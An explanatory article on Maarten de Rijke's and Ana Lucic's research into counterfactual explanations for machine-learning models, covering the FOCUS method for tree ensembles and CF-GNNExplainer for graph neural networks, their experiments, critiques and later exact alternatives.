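# Maarten de Rijke's research on counterfactual explanations and AI explainability

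## What counterfactual explanations are and why de Rijke's group studied them

Maarten de Rijke is a professor of artificial intelligence and information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam who works on search engines, recommender systems and conversational assistants. According to his university biography, he studied philosophy and mathematics before earning a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and he has supervised more than 100 doctoral students. One of them, Ana Lucic (also spelled Lučić), worked with him on explainable AI, research that aims to show people why a machine-learning model makes its predictions.

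Such a model learns its rules from data, and it may have so many numerical parameters that even its builders cannot see why two similar cases got different predictions. Lucic says in AIhub's *Applying explainable AI algorithms to healthcare* (2022) that "it's not clear how the input contributes to the output." A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have led to a different prediction, without describing the parameters.

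*FOCUS* (2019), a paper by Lucic, Haned, Harrie Oosterhuis and de Rijke, uses the example of a bank that turns down a loan application because of a model's prediction. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been €1,000 higher. If the applicant earns €30,000, the same application with an income of €31,000 is a counterfactual example, a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different prediction. The counterfactual explanation is the difference between the two applications, €1,000 of extra income.

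An income of €50,000 might also have secured the loan, as might a request for a smaller amount. Choosing among these candidates requires a distance function d, which measures how far a changed input x̄ lies from the original input x. Lucic and Haned look for the x̄ that minimizes d(x, x̄) while the model's most probable label for x̄ differs from its label for x. The explanation is the difference, x̄ − x. They call this result optimal but warn that it is optimal only in an algorithmic sense. The change with the smallest distance may not be the easiest one for a person to make.

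### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this search into an optimisation problem of a kind that machine-learning software already handles well. In the notation that Lucic and her co-authors later used, the quantity to minimise is

loss = prediction loss + β × distance loss

The prediction loss is high while the model still gives the old prediction, and falls as the changed input moves towards a different prediction. The distance loss is d(x, x̄). The positive number β sets how much the distance loss counts relative to the prediction loss. A large β keeps the search close to the original input, but the search may never reach a different prediction. The prediction changes more readily when β is small, though the search may stop further from the original input than necessary.

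Wachter and colleagues wrote the formula as λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input x′ and y′ is the output the person wants. This is the same trade-off, but with the weight on the prediction term. They minimize this expression, then raise λ and minimize it again until the output is close enough to y′. They also start the search from several random points, because a single run can get stuck at a solution that is better only than those near it. If the runs find different solutions, a person could receive several of them as alternatives.

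The search uses gradient descent. In ordinary training, this algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would affect the error, shifts them all slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Here it adjusts the input instead, keeping the parameters fixed. Each step requires the slope of the loss with respect to income, loan size and every other feature, which exists only if the model is differentiable, meaning that its output varies smoothly with its input.

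Neural networks usually meet this condition, but decision trees do not. If a tree tests whether income exceeds €30,500, its output is the same at €30,000 and €30,400, so the slope is zero and gives the algorithm no direction to move in. At the threshold the output jumps, so it has no slope there. Combining hundreds of trees into a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, adds more jumps, but the output is still flat between them. This was a serious gap because companies widely use tree ensembles on tabular data, the rows and columns in which a bank or a shop keeps its records. The group developed FOCUS to close it.

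The choice of distance function can matter as much as the search. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to be different for a student to receive an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the procedure tended to change the grade-point average, which has a much narrower range than the exam score. For one student with a grade-point average of 2.7, it proposed 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. The researchers then kept the same network but divided each squared change by the spread of that feature in the data, and the student now needed a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, up from 18.3.

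For general use they recommended Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes, each divided by a measure of how much the feature normally varies. Explanations found with this distance tend to leave most features unchanged, so they are short enough to read.

### Feature importance, recourse and adversarial examples

Many explanation methods give each feature an importance score for its contribution to a prediction. A loan applicant might learn from these scores that income counted most and age second, but not how much more income would have been enough. Some popular methods obtain the scores by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. Lucic and Haned point out that the imitation is not guaranteed to be faithful, and Wachter and colleagues found that such local models can give widely varying estimates of importance even when there is only one variable.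 Counterfactual examples are easier to check because anyone with access to the original model can run the changed input through it and see whether the prediction changes. However, one counterfactual explanation describes only one route to a different prediction. Wachter and colleagues concede that this route may require changing something the person cannot alter, while a more useful route goes unmentioned.

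Research on algorithmic recourse addresses that problem directly. It looks for changes that a person affected by a decision could actually make, usually by fixing in advance which features the search may change, such as savings but not age or marital status. Lucic and Haned did not take this approach, partly because existing recourse methods required linear or differentiable models, or knowledge of cause and effect that organisations rarely have. They also objected that fixing the list in advance lets developers decide what other people can change, when what is feasible for one applicant may be impossible for the next. It also hides information that applicants cannot act on but can object to, such as the fact that a different age would have changed the decision. Lucic and Haned preferred to offer a "menu of options", which varies with the distance function, and let the person choose.

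This argument is persuasive when the goal is to contest a decision. It is weaker for someone who just wants the loan, because they can't use an explanation that involves being 25 years younger. Lučić (2022) accepts this in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, where she describes the changes as candidates with no guarantee of recourse.

Adversarial examples are even more closely related to counterfactual explanations. An attacker makes them by altering inputs slightly so that a model gets them wrong, as when invisible changes to a few pixels make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Wachter and colleagues noted that one well-known attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, which makes it "a counterfactual by a different name". Lucic and Haned say the main difference is intent, since the attacker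 wants to fool the model and the explainer wants to explain it. Because a counterfactual explanation consists of the change, people also have to be able to see and understand it, whereas an attack on an image works best when nobody can see the change.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images, which are related to counterfactual examples, fool models because they lie slightly outside the range of real images. A search for counterfactual examples can similarly return an applicant or a grade-point average that could not exist, even when its distance from the original is low.

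### What the explanations were for

Wachter and colleagues proposed that explaining an automated decision should help the person it affects understand it, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result next time. Lucic adopts all three aims in her thesis, writing that explanations can show how a model arrived at a decision and how to change or contest it. She adds a reason from the social sciences, citing Tim Miller's advice that explanations should be contrastive, meaning they should let a person compare the actual case with one that turned out differently.

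The law-school experiment shows how far a counterfactual explanation serves the second aim. Once the researchers restricted race to the two codes in the data, the counterfactual examples under plain squared distance changed every black student's race to white and left white students' race unchanged. This is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But race may still have mattered even if an explanation leaves it unchanged, because the explanation includes only some of the features the prediction depends on. An applicant can therefore use a counterfactual explanation to support a complaint, although a bank can't use one to prove that its decision didn't depend on race.

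Lučić presents the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, as giving individuals a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Wachter and colleagues, however, wrote in 2017 that the regulation contains no legally binding right of this kind. They wanted organisations to supply counterfactual explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the law required it.

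The two also differ over the "black box" in Wachter's title. The phrase is accurate for the applicant, who doesn't need to understand the inside of the model to see that another €1,000 would have been enough. Lučić, writing about the people who build the explanations, finds it "somewhat contradictory" to interpret a model while treating its workings as inaccessible. She argues that the model is fully accessible in many practical settings, and that an explanation method may as well use that access, except in cases such as audits. In line with this reasoning, FOCUS and CF-GNNExplainer, the group's method for graph neural networks, both use the model's internals.

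All of this comes under transparency, which Lučić defines broadly as "mechanisms that provide insight into an ML model". She divides explanations into behaviour-based and process-based types. Behaviour-based explanations, such as feature-importance scores and counterfactual explanations, concern how a model gets from input to prediction. Process-based explanations concern how people collected and prepared the data and how they trained and tested the model.

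Her example of process-based work is a compulsory four-week course in the Amsterdam master's programme in AI. About 150 students a year learn about fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency by rebuilding published algorithms and checking whether they can reproduce the reported results. Of the 23 reports accepted by an international reproducibility competition in 2021, 9 came from this course.

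De Rijke's own public statements on explainability are more general. The abstract of his conference talk *Beyond-Accuracy Goals, Again* (de Rijke, 2023) distinguishes two ways for an AI system to gain trust. The intrinsic way is to reveal the system's inner workings "through explainability". The extrinsic way is for its developers to show that the system upholds verifiable guarantees, for instance on accuracy, equal treatment of different groups or resistance to manipulation. He made the same distinction, between transparency and robustness, in a talk announced in the University of Maryland's *CLIP Colloquium*.

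His more recent plans focus mostly on guarantees. In 2025 the European Research Council awarded him 2.5 million euros for a project called UNITE, according to the University of Amsterdam's *ERC Advanced Grant for Maarten de Rijke* (2025). The project concerns generative information retrieval, in which a model stores a whole document collection in its parameters instead of looking documents up in an index. In the project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, de Rijke names accuracy, reliability and resilience as the main lines of work and says he will "also study ways to probe" such systems to aid explainability, reproducibility and safety. He does not mention counterfactual explanations in any of these texts, so the aims of understanding, contesting and changing decisions are best credited to the joint papers and to Lucic's thesis.

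### Who did the work and who paid for it

Lucic defended the thesis on 23 September 2022. De Rijke was her promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate, and Hinda Haned was co-promotor. The thesis has three parts. The first covers FOCUS and CF-GNNExplainer, the second covers a study of how people respond to explanations of errors in sales forecasts, and the third covers the reproducibility course.

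Funding came from the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit body where Lucic held a fellowship) and the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize. De Rijke and Haned also gave Ahold Delhaize as a second affiliation on the FOCUS preprint, and ADM+S's *Maarten de Rijke*, a profile from an Australian research centre, lists him as the company's vice-president for personalization and relevance. The university and the company also ran a joint laboratory, now completed. Explainable AI was one of its three core themes, according to the *AIRLab* page of the national Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), which de Rijke directs. These links probably help explain why a group known for search technology took up sales forecasting.

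According to Lučić, she and Oosterhuis designed FOCUS, and she alone designed CF-GNNExplainer and the method for explaining forecasting errors. She ran the experiments for all three and did most of the writing, though every co-author, including de Rijke, contributed to it. She credits de Rijke with more than writing only for the course, which she and Maurits Bleeker designed and the three of them put into practice.

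## FOCUS: finding the smallest change that alters a tree ensemble's decision

FOCUS (Flexible Optimizable Counterfactual Explanations for Tree Ensembles) uses gradient descent to search for counterfactual examples. A tree ensemble has no usable gradients, so FOCUS builds a smooth copy of the ensemble, computes gradients on the copy, and checks the result on the original. Lucic and Haned presented the method at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2022, a little over two years after the first preprint.

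### A smooth copy of the trees

A decision tree is a series of tests, or splits, that each compare one feature with a threshold. An application follows the branches down to a leaf, which holds the tree's probability for each class.

Suppose a tree has a single split, on a feature that runs from 0 to 1. The approval probability is 0.9 above a threshold of 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise, so an applicant at 0.4 is refused. At 0.45 the probability is still 0.2, so the slope is zero.

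FOCUS replaces the hard test with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

weight of the upper branch = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(x − θ)))

Here x is the feature value, θ is the threshold and σ sets how steep the curve is. With σ = 10, the applicant at 0.4 gets a weight of 0.269 on the upper branch and 0.731 on the lower one. The approval probability in the smooth copy is 0.269 × 0.9 + 0.731 × 0.2, or about 0.39. The slope at this point is about 1.4, so raising the input by 0.01 adds about 0.014 to the approval probability. Gradient descent can now use this slope to move the input upward.

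The copy is a poor judge of when to stop, however. Its approval probability passes 0.5 at an input of about 0.47, where the real tree still gives a refusal. FOCUS therefore leaves that decision to the original model, through the prediction loss:

prediction loss = [1 if the original model still gives the old prediction, otherwise 0] × the copy's probability for the old prediction

At an input of 0.4, the prediction loss is 0.61. It shrinks as the input rises, but drops to zero only when the input passes 0.5 and the real tree's prediction changes. After that, only the distance loss remains, pulling the input back towards 0.4. If the old prediction returns, so does the prediction loss. In Lucic and Haned's experiments, the average distance likewise grew until every instance had a counterfactual example, and then fell.

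In a tree with several levels, FOCUS multiplies the branch weights along each path to get a weight for each leaf, then averages the leaves' probabilities using those weights. An ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, some of which may count more than others, and picks the class with the highest total. Picking the highest is another abrupt jump, so FOCUS replaces it with a softmax, a function that turns the totals into probabilities:

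probability of class y = e^(τ × S_y) / the sum of e^(τ × S) over all classes

S_y is the total for class y from the smoothed trees. The number τ is the temperature, and a high τ gives almost all the probability to the class in the lead. (Many other uses of softmax divide by the temperature, so there a high value has the opposite effect.)

As σ and τ grow without limit, the copy approaches the original and the flat steps return. In the invented example, σ = 100 leaves a slope of only 0.003 at 0.4. With σ = 1, the slope is gentle but the copy is wrong, since it already gives the applicant an approval probability of 0.53. A useful σ lies between these values and depends on the model and the data.

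### Four distance functions, four pieces of advice

FOCUS works with any differentiable distance function. Lucic and Haned showed how the choice of function affects an explanation, using HELOC, a credit dataset of 10,459 customers from a 2017 explainable machine learning competition. The model predicts whether a customer will default, and the bank refuses a loan to anyone predicted to default. Lucic and Haned applied FOCUS to one refused customer and one random forest, using four distance functions.

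| Distance function | What it measures | Changes in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Straight-line distance | Small changes to several features |
| Manhattan | Sum of the absolute changes | Large changes to two features |
| Cosine | Change in the proportions between features | Changes to almost all features |
| Mahalanobis | Distance adjusted for correlations between features | Changes to almost all features |

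The Manhattan explanation is the easiest to describe. The customer would have to raise a credit score by 62 and lower credit utilisation, the balance owed as a share of the credit limit, by 58. Both changes go in the direction one would expect from the dataset's documentation.

Two of the other explanations conflict, since the cosine explanation increases the percentage of accounts that carry a balance and the Mahalanobis explanation decreases it. Both change the prediction, which is possible because a tree ensemble's output can both rise and fall as a feature increases. A customer who saw both explanations would not know whether a higher percentage was good or bad.

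At about the same time as FOCUS appeared, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook, including that a change in a feature's value corresponds to something a person can do. Lučić concedes that, in the credit example, it is unclear how anyone would raise a credit score by 62 without knowing how the score was calculated, though she attributes this to the feature and not to FOCUS. Lowering utilisation means spending less or getting a higher credit limit, but the lender usually decides the limit, and someone with several dependants may have little room to cut spending.

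Another assumption is that changes in different features can be compared on a common scale. Any distance function needs such a scale, and Barocas and colleagues deny that the distribution of the training data alone can supply it. The FOCUS experiments scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so under Euclidean or Manhattan distance, moving a credit score across half its range counted the same as doing so for utilisation, however different the effort. Barocas and colleagues also list the assumptions that the model is stable over time and monotonic, meaning that more of a feature always pushes the prediction the same way. The two conflicting explanations show that the HELOC model was not monotonic.

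Lucic and Haned replied that a person chooses from a "menu of options", a phrase they took from Barocas and colleagues and used in a draft from October 2020. The published text keeps this position without using the phrase.

That is a reasonable answer to the worry about actions, since a customer can ignore an option that is out of reach. It is a weaker answer to the worry about commensurability. All four options come from general formulas that don't account for how hard a change would be for this customer, and in practice the bank would choose the formulas. Barocas and colleagues warn about decision makers having this power. FOCUS could in principle use a distance function weighted by how hard each change is for the customer, but the experiments did not include one. The group planned a study of which distance functions people prefer. Its study of explanations for sales forecasts did involve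 users, but tested a different method.

### Tests against two earlier methods

The experiments used HELOC and three other datasets: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants, predicted to reoffend or not), Wine Quality (4,898 white wines, rated high quality or not) and Shopping (12,330 visits to a website, with or without a purchase). Lucic and Haned trained three models on 70% of each dataset, for a total of 12: a single decision tree, a random forest and an adaptive boosting model, which builds trees in sequence and gives more weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong. They drew the instances to explain from the remaining 30%. They removed all categorical features, so the experiments do not show how FOCUS would handle a change of occupation or type of housing.

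Their first baseline was Feature Tweaking, which Tolomei and colleagues published in 2017. It searches each tree for leaves that give a different prediction, moves the features just far enough past the thresholds to reach those leaves, and keeps the result closest to the original input. This can fail because changing one tree's output may not change the ensemble's. In a small illustration with three boosted trees, Feature Tweaking produced three changed inputs, none of which altered the ensemble's prediction.

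With 12 models and three distance functions there were 36 comparisons of mean distance.

| Distance function | FOCUS closer | Feature Tweaking closer | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Cosine | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Manhattan | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 8 |

More than half of the wins came from cosine distance, which is an odd measure of effort because it depends only on the proportions between features. Doubling every feature, for example, gives a cosine distance of zero. With Manhattan distance, which tends to produce short, readable explanations, the two methods performed equally well.

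The results also depended on the kind of model. With adaptive boosting, FOCUS found closer counterfactual examples than Feature Tweaking in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its examples were never significantly farther away. For single trees, where Feature Tweaking's main weakness does not arise, FOCUS's examples were closer in 3 comparisons and Feature Tweaking's in 6. The gaps could be large in both directions. On the boosted Shopping model, the mean Euclidean distance was 0.028 for FOCUS and 0.126 for Feature Tweaking. On the Wine Quality random forest, the mean Manhattan distance was 0.312 for FOCUS and 0.223 for Feature Tweaking, and only 5.4% of FOCUS's examples were closer than Feature Tweaking's.

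The second baseline was DACE, which Kanamori and colleagues introduced in 2020. DACE minimises Mahalanobis distance plus a penalty for counterfactual examples that look like outliers in the data. It uses integer programming, a technique that expresses a problem as linear constraints, some on whole-number variables, and passes it to a general-purpose solver. The free version of the solver could handle only 6 of the 12 models. All four random forests (500 trees each) and two of the boosted models were too large. On the other six, DACE found counterfactual examples for between 10% and 45% of instances.

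Where both FOCUS and DACE had an answer, FOCUS's was significantly closer to the original in 5 of the 6 settings, with no significant difference in the sixth. The comparison somewhat favours FOCUS because it scored only distance, while DACE was also trying to avoid implausible applicants. The limit on model size also came partly from the solver's licence.

FOCUS had a success rate of 100% on all 12 models. This is partly a result of how Lucic and Haned chose σ, τ, the weight β on the distance loss and the step size. Their first criterion was that the settings produce a valid counterfactual example for every instance, and their second was the smallest mean distance. The 100% therefore shows that suitable settings existed for these models, but not that FOCUS will succeed on a new model without a search for them. Lucic and Haned also tuned the baselines, Feature Tweaking and DACE, to find as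 many counterfactual examples as possible, but Feature Tweaking still missed some instances for the boosted Wine Quality and Shopping models.

### A replication

Kyosuke Morita of Heidelberg University repeated the experiments with the original code, data and models, and presented the results at NeurIPS in 2023. *[Re] FOCUS* again reports counterfactual examples for every instance in the four datasets. The mean distances differed slightly from the published ones, and half of the models still did better than the existing method. Morita obtained the settings from the original authors, so the replication confirms the tuned result but doesn't show how FOCUS performs without tuning.

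He also tested the method on German Credit, a dataset that the FOCUS paper had not used. It found counterfactual examples for every instance with a single decision tree, but one experiment failed because it ran out of memory. In the slides of the talk, Morita, in *[Re] FOCUS*, sums up the success rate across all his experiments as "most instances". He also found that performance depended heavily on the settings, especially σ, as expected, since σ controls both the accuracy of the copy and the size of its slopes.

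The whole replication took about 33 hours on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Morita found the code hard to follow because it relied on outdated packages and had few comments. An open-source Python package, CFXplorer, now implements the method.

### Methods that guarantee the smallest change

FOCUS may not find the closest counterfactual example, because gradient descent can get stuck before reaching it, although Lucic and Haned call the method's output optimal. Their comparisons with other methods cannot show how far the output is from the closest example, because none of the methods they tested computes the true minimum distance for the same task.

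Parmentier and Vidal (2021) showed in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* that computing the true minimum was practical. A tree ensemble's output depends only on which side of each threshold a feature is on, so the number of distinct cases is finite, though enormous. Their method, OCEAN, represents each choice of branch as a yes-or-no variable and adds constraints so that all the choices fit a single set of feature values. An integer-programming solver then discards whole groups of combinations until it can prove that no closer counterfactual example exists.

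OCEAN took between about half a second and three seconds per explanation for random forests of 100 trees on eight datasets. Even the hardest cases, with up to 500 trees, took less than two minutes. Lučić describes integer programming in her thesis as potentially "extremely computationally intensive", which matches her experience with DACE, but OCEAN had already eliminated much of that computation. OCEAN also handles categorical features and can hold a feature such as sex fixed or prevent age from decreasing.

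Parmentier and Vidal ran Feature Tweaking on the same forests. On six datasets its changes were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as large as necessary by Manhattan distance, and on the other two it found no valid counterfactual example. This makes it a weak baseline for judging FOCUS. They described FOCUS but did not run it, so one can only guess how far its changes exceed the minimum. On COMPAS, Feature Tweaking's changes were 4.5 times the minimum, and Lucic and Haned had found no significant difference between Feature Tweaking and FOCUS for a COMPAS random forest with the same distance. The two teams used different forests and features, so their figures cannot be combined exactly, but they give reason to suspect that FOCUS's changes are often larger than necessary too.

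OCEAN also revealed a problem with seeking the smallest change. Parmentier and Vidal tested a requirement that counterfactual examples resemble the most typical 90% of cases in the desired class. On a dataset of credit card defaults, none of the unrestricted explanations met this requirement, and meeting it raised the average size of the change from 0.03 to 0.56. The smallest changes had produced customers unlike any in the model's training data. FOCUS has no such requirement, although Mahalanobis distance partly accounts for how features vary together.

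Exact methods have since become faster. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, divide the input space once into boxes where the prediction is constant. The closest counterfactual example is then in the nearest box with a different prediction, and finding it can take a few milliseconds. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared several kinds of exact solver on ten datasets. Constraint programming, which works directly with the intervals between thresholds, did best overall. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes exact methods as particularly successful for tree ensembles.

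The solver comparison classifies FOCUS as a heuristic, a method without a guarantee, and criticises heuristics for changes that can be more than ten times larger than necessary. It cites evidence from OCEAN and *Counterfactual Maps*, and neither study ran FOCUS. The criticism is plausible, but none of these comparisons measured how far FOCUS's changes are from the minimum.

FOCUS is still more flexible in how it measures distance. It can use cosine distance or any other differentiable function, whereas OCEAN is designed for convex distance functions that sum over features, with extensions for a few other cases. For an ordinary loan decision with Manhattan distance, an exact solver is now the better choice because it is fast and its answer does not depend on σ.

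A counterfactual example from FOCUS is a single point that tends to lie just past a threshold, and the original model's prediction is certain only for that exact combination of values. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compute explanations that cover a whole region. They specify which features must take new values and which must stay the same, and prove that the prediction changes whatever values the other features take. In their tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally required no more feature changes than popular methods that return a single point. A bank customer could then follow the advice without worrying about the remaining entries on the application, unless the bank retrained its model.

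## CF-GNNExplainer: finding the links that decide a graph neural network's prediction

FOCUS explains predictions about the rows of a table, which the model treats separately. Other data consist of items and the links between them, such as papers that cite each other or atoms that share chemical bonds. A graph represents the items as nodes and the links as edges, and a graph neural network (GNN) uses both to make predictions. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) extended the group's gradient-based search to these models. It looks for the fewest edges whose removal changes the prediction for a node.

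De Rijke's other co-authors on the paper included Gabriele Tolomei and Fabrizio Silvestri, both of Sapienza University of Rome. Tolomei's Feature Tweaking had been the first baseline for FOCUS. In her thesis, Lučić thanks Silvestri for letting her do her internship project with him unofficially after the pandemic ruled out a formal internship, and she calls the resulting chapter her favourite.

### How a GNN uses a node's neighbourhood

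A GNN takes two tables as input. The adjacency matrix, A, has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix, X, holds each node's own data, such as the words in a paper. Each layer recalculates a node's numbers by combining them with those of its direct neighbours, so the first layer brings in information from the neighbours and the second from the neighbours' neighbours. In a network with three layers, nothing more than three steps away can affect a node's prediction, so an explanation can ignore the rest of the graph.

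For a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, with a single layer, the calculation is

prediction = softmax[D^(−1/2) × (A + I) × D^(−1/2) × X × W]

Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, so each node keeps some of its own information. D contains the number of links each node has, and dividing by the square root of D on both sides stops well-connected nodes from dominating. W contains the weights the model learned in training, and the softmax turns the results into a probability for each class.

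The best-known earlier explainer, GNNExplainer, introduced by Ying and colleagues in 2019, returns the part of the graph most relevant to a prediction. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes GNNExplainer's aim as maximising mutual information, a measure of how much the selected part reveals about the original prediction. The user must choose in advance how many edges to select. If the user chooses six, deleting them all may leave the prediction unchanged because other edges also support it, or deleting just one might have been enough to change it.

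### Deleting edges by gradient descent

CF-GNNExplainer itself determines how many edges to delete. It uses a mask, a matrix P of ones and zeros with an entry for each pair of nodes in the neighbourhood. Multiplying P and the adjacency matrix A entry by entry keeps an edge where the mask has a 1 and deletes it where the mask has a 0. The mask never deletes a node's link to itself. Srinivas and colleagues had used such masks to remove unneeded weights from neural networks during training, whereas Lucic and colleagues keep the weights fixed and remove parts of the data.

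Gradient descent can't work directly on a matrix of ones and zeros because the entries can't change gradually, so the search adjusts a second matrix, P̂, whose entries are real numbers that all start at 1. A sigmoid, as in FOCUS, converts each entry to a value between 0 and 1. Values below 0.5 then become 0 in the mask and the rest become 1. Since the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, the mask removes an edge when its entry in P̂ falls below zero.

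A hypothetical node has three edges, whose entries start at 1. The sigmoid converts each entry to 0.73, so the mask keeps all three edges. After some updates, the entries might be 0.6, −0.1 and 0.9. The sigmoid converts these to 0.65, 0.48 and 0.71, and the mask becomes 1, 0, 1. The original GNN then makes a prediction for the node without its second edge. If the prediction changes, the search has found a counterfactual example that deletes one edge. The search continues, but a later counterfactual example that deletes two edges would not replace this one.

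The updates reduce the same kind of loss as in FOCUS, a prediction loss plus β times a distance loss. The distance is the number of deleted edges, and the prediction loss is

prediction loss = [1 if the GNN still gives the old prediction, otherwise 0] × log p

where p is the probability of the old prediction after the deletions. Lowering log p means lowering p, so the search favours deletions that make the GNN less sure of its old answer. Once the prediction changes, the distance loss pushes the search to restore edges.

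The printed algorithm adds the gradient to P̂, which would increase the loss. This is evidently a misprint, because the text describes minimising it. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the method, has a minus sign in this step.

In the experiments, the search ran for 500 rounds and returned the smallest successful deletion it found. As with FOCUS, a smaller one may exist, but the result is repeatable. Every search starts from the same matrix of ones, and Lucic and colleagues got identical results with five different random seeds.

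### Tests on artificial graphs

The tests used three artificial graphs from the GNNExplainer paper. Each consists of a base graph with small patterns, called motifs, attached at random places, plus some extra random edges. The GNN has to predict whether a node belongs to a motif. In Tree-Cycles (871 nodes) the motifs are cycles attached to a binary tree, and in Tree-Grid (1,231 nodes) they are three-by-three grids. In BA-Shapes (700 nodes) they are five-node "houses", and the GNN must also predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of its house. BA-Shapes is much denser. The part of the graph that can affect a prediction averages about 1,106 edges, compared with 19 in Tree-Cycles.

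Lucic and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN on each graph and compared CF-GNNExplainer with four baselines. The first tried random masks and kept the smallest successful deletion. The second kept only the node's immediate neighbourhood (its direct links and any links among its neighbours), and the third deleted that neighbourhood. The fourth deleted the edges that GNNExplainer selected.

Each cell in the table gives the success rate, the average number of edges removed and the accuracy. The paper reports "fidelity", the share of nodes whose prediction did not change, so the success rate is one minus fidelity.

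| Method | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 79%; 2.09; 94% | 93%; 1.47; 96% | 61%; 2.39; 96% |
| Random masks | 100%; 4.70; 63% | 100%; 9.06; 77% | 100%; 503.31; 17% |
| Keep only the neighbourhood | 68%; 15.64; 45% | 68%; 29.30; 72% | 40%; 504.18; 18% |
| Delete the neighbourhood | 54%; 2.11; none | 39%; 2.27; none | 79%; 10.56; 99% |
| Delete GNNExplainer's edges | 45%; 6.00; 46% | 66%; 8.00; 74% | 19%; 6.00; 27% |

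CF-GNNExplainer made the smallest changes on all three graphs. GNNExplainer did poorly, but Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that it was never meant for this task.

On BA-Shapes, though, simply deleting the neighbourhood changed the prediction for 79% of nodes, compared with 61% for CF-GNNExplainer, and was slightly more accurate. But it removed more than four times as many edges, so someone who wants a short explanation would still prefer CF-GNNExplainer when it finds one.

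The random masks changed the prediction of every node, so a counterfactual example that only deletes edges existed in every case. CF-GNNExplainer therefore failed to find one for 39% of the nodes in BA-Shapes because of its search and the search settings, rather than the restriction to deletions.

Accuracy is measured only on nodes that the GNN places in a motif, and an explanation counts as correct if every edge it removes lies inside the motif. This assumes that the GNN uses the motif to classify its nodes, as the graph's designers intended. The neighbourhood test gives some reason to doubt this. In Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, deleting the whole neighbourhood never changed the prediction for a motif node, which is why the table has no accuracy figure there. These GNNs evidently still placed a node in a cycle or grid when it had no links, so an explanation can match the graph's design without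 matching what the model learned.

### Limits and the claim to be first

CF-GNNExplainer can only delete edges, and it explains only predictions about single nodes. As future work, Lucic and colleagues listed changing node features, explaining predictions about whole graphs and running a user study. They used artificial graphs because they knew of no real node-classification dataset with known correct explanations.

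These limits matter for the paper's motivating example, drug discovery. If a GNN predicts that a molecule lacks a useful property, a counterfactual explanation could show a chemist the smallest change that would make the GNN predict the property. But the GNN's prediction here is about a whole graph, and the change might well require a new bond. In an early version of the abstract, Lucic and colleagues criticised existing explainers for offering no "clear opportunity for recourse". In the published abstract, they drop the word "recourse" and say only that their method shows how to reach "an alternative outcome", which fits the experiments better.

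The February 2021 preprint presented CF-GNNExplainer as the first method for generating counterfactual explanations for GNNs. In her thesis the following year, Lučić calls it "one of the first", although she maintains in a footnote that no such method for graph data existed when she and her colleagues wrote the paper. "One of the first" is the safer claim, because the thesis also cites a 2019 method by Kang and colleagues that generates counterfactual examples for link prediction, the task of predicting whether two nodes share an edge. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) still credits CF-GNNExplainer as the method that "first studies" counterfactual explanations for GNNs.

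### Necessary edges and sufficient edges

CF-GNNExplainer looks for necessary edges, whose removal changes the prediction, while GNNExplainer looks for edges that come close to being sufficient, meaning that they preserve the prediction on their own. Tan and colleagues combined the two aims in CF², presented in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022). They also proposed scoring explanations by how often the selected edges are necessary and how often they are sufficient, which doesn't require knowing the correct edges. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules, this score ranked explainers in the same order as F1, a standard measure of agreement with the known correct edges. Its correlation with plain accuracy was weaker on two of the three datasets, at 0.66 or 0.79 depending on the formula.

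*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) was the first benchmark to include counterfactual explainers for GNNs. It covered four of them and seven explainers of the GNNExplainer type. The two main weaknesses it found were that explanations were unstable on noisy data and that counterfactual explainers often proposed infeasible changes. The survey of trustworthy graph learning had already rated a rival, RCExplainer, as more robust to noise than CF-GNNExplainer.

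### Adding links and changing features

Most later criticism concerns the fact that CF-GNNExplainer only deletes edges. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan model that approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections in a social network. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. One more connection would get her the loan, but deleting connections can't help her.

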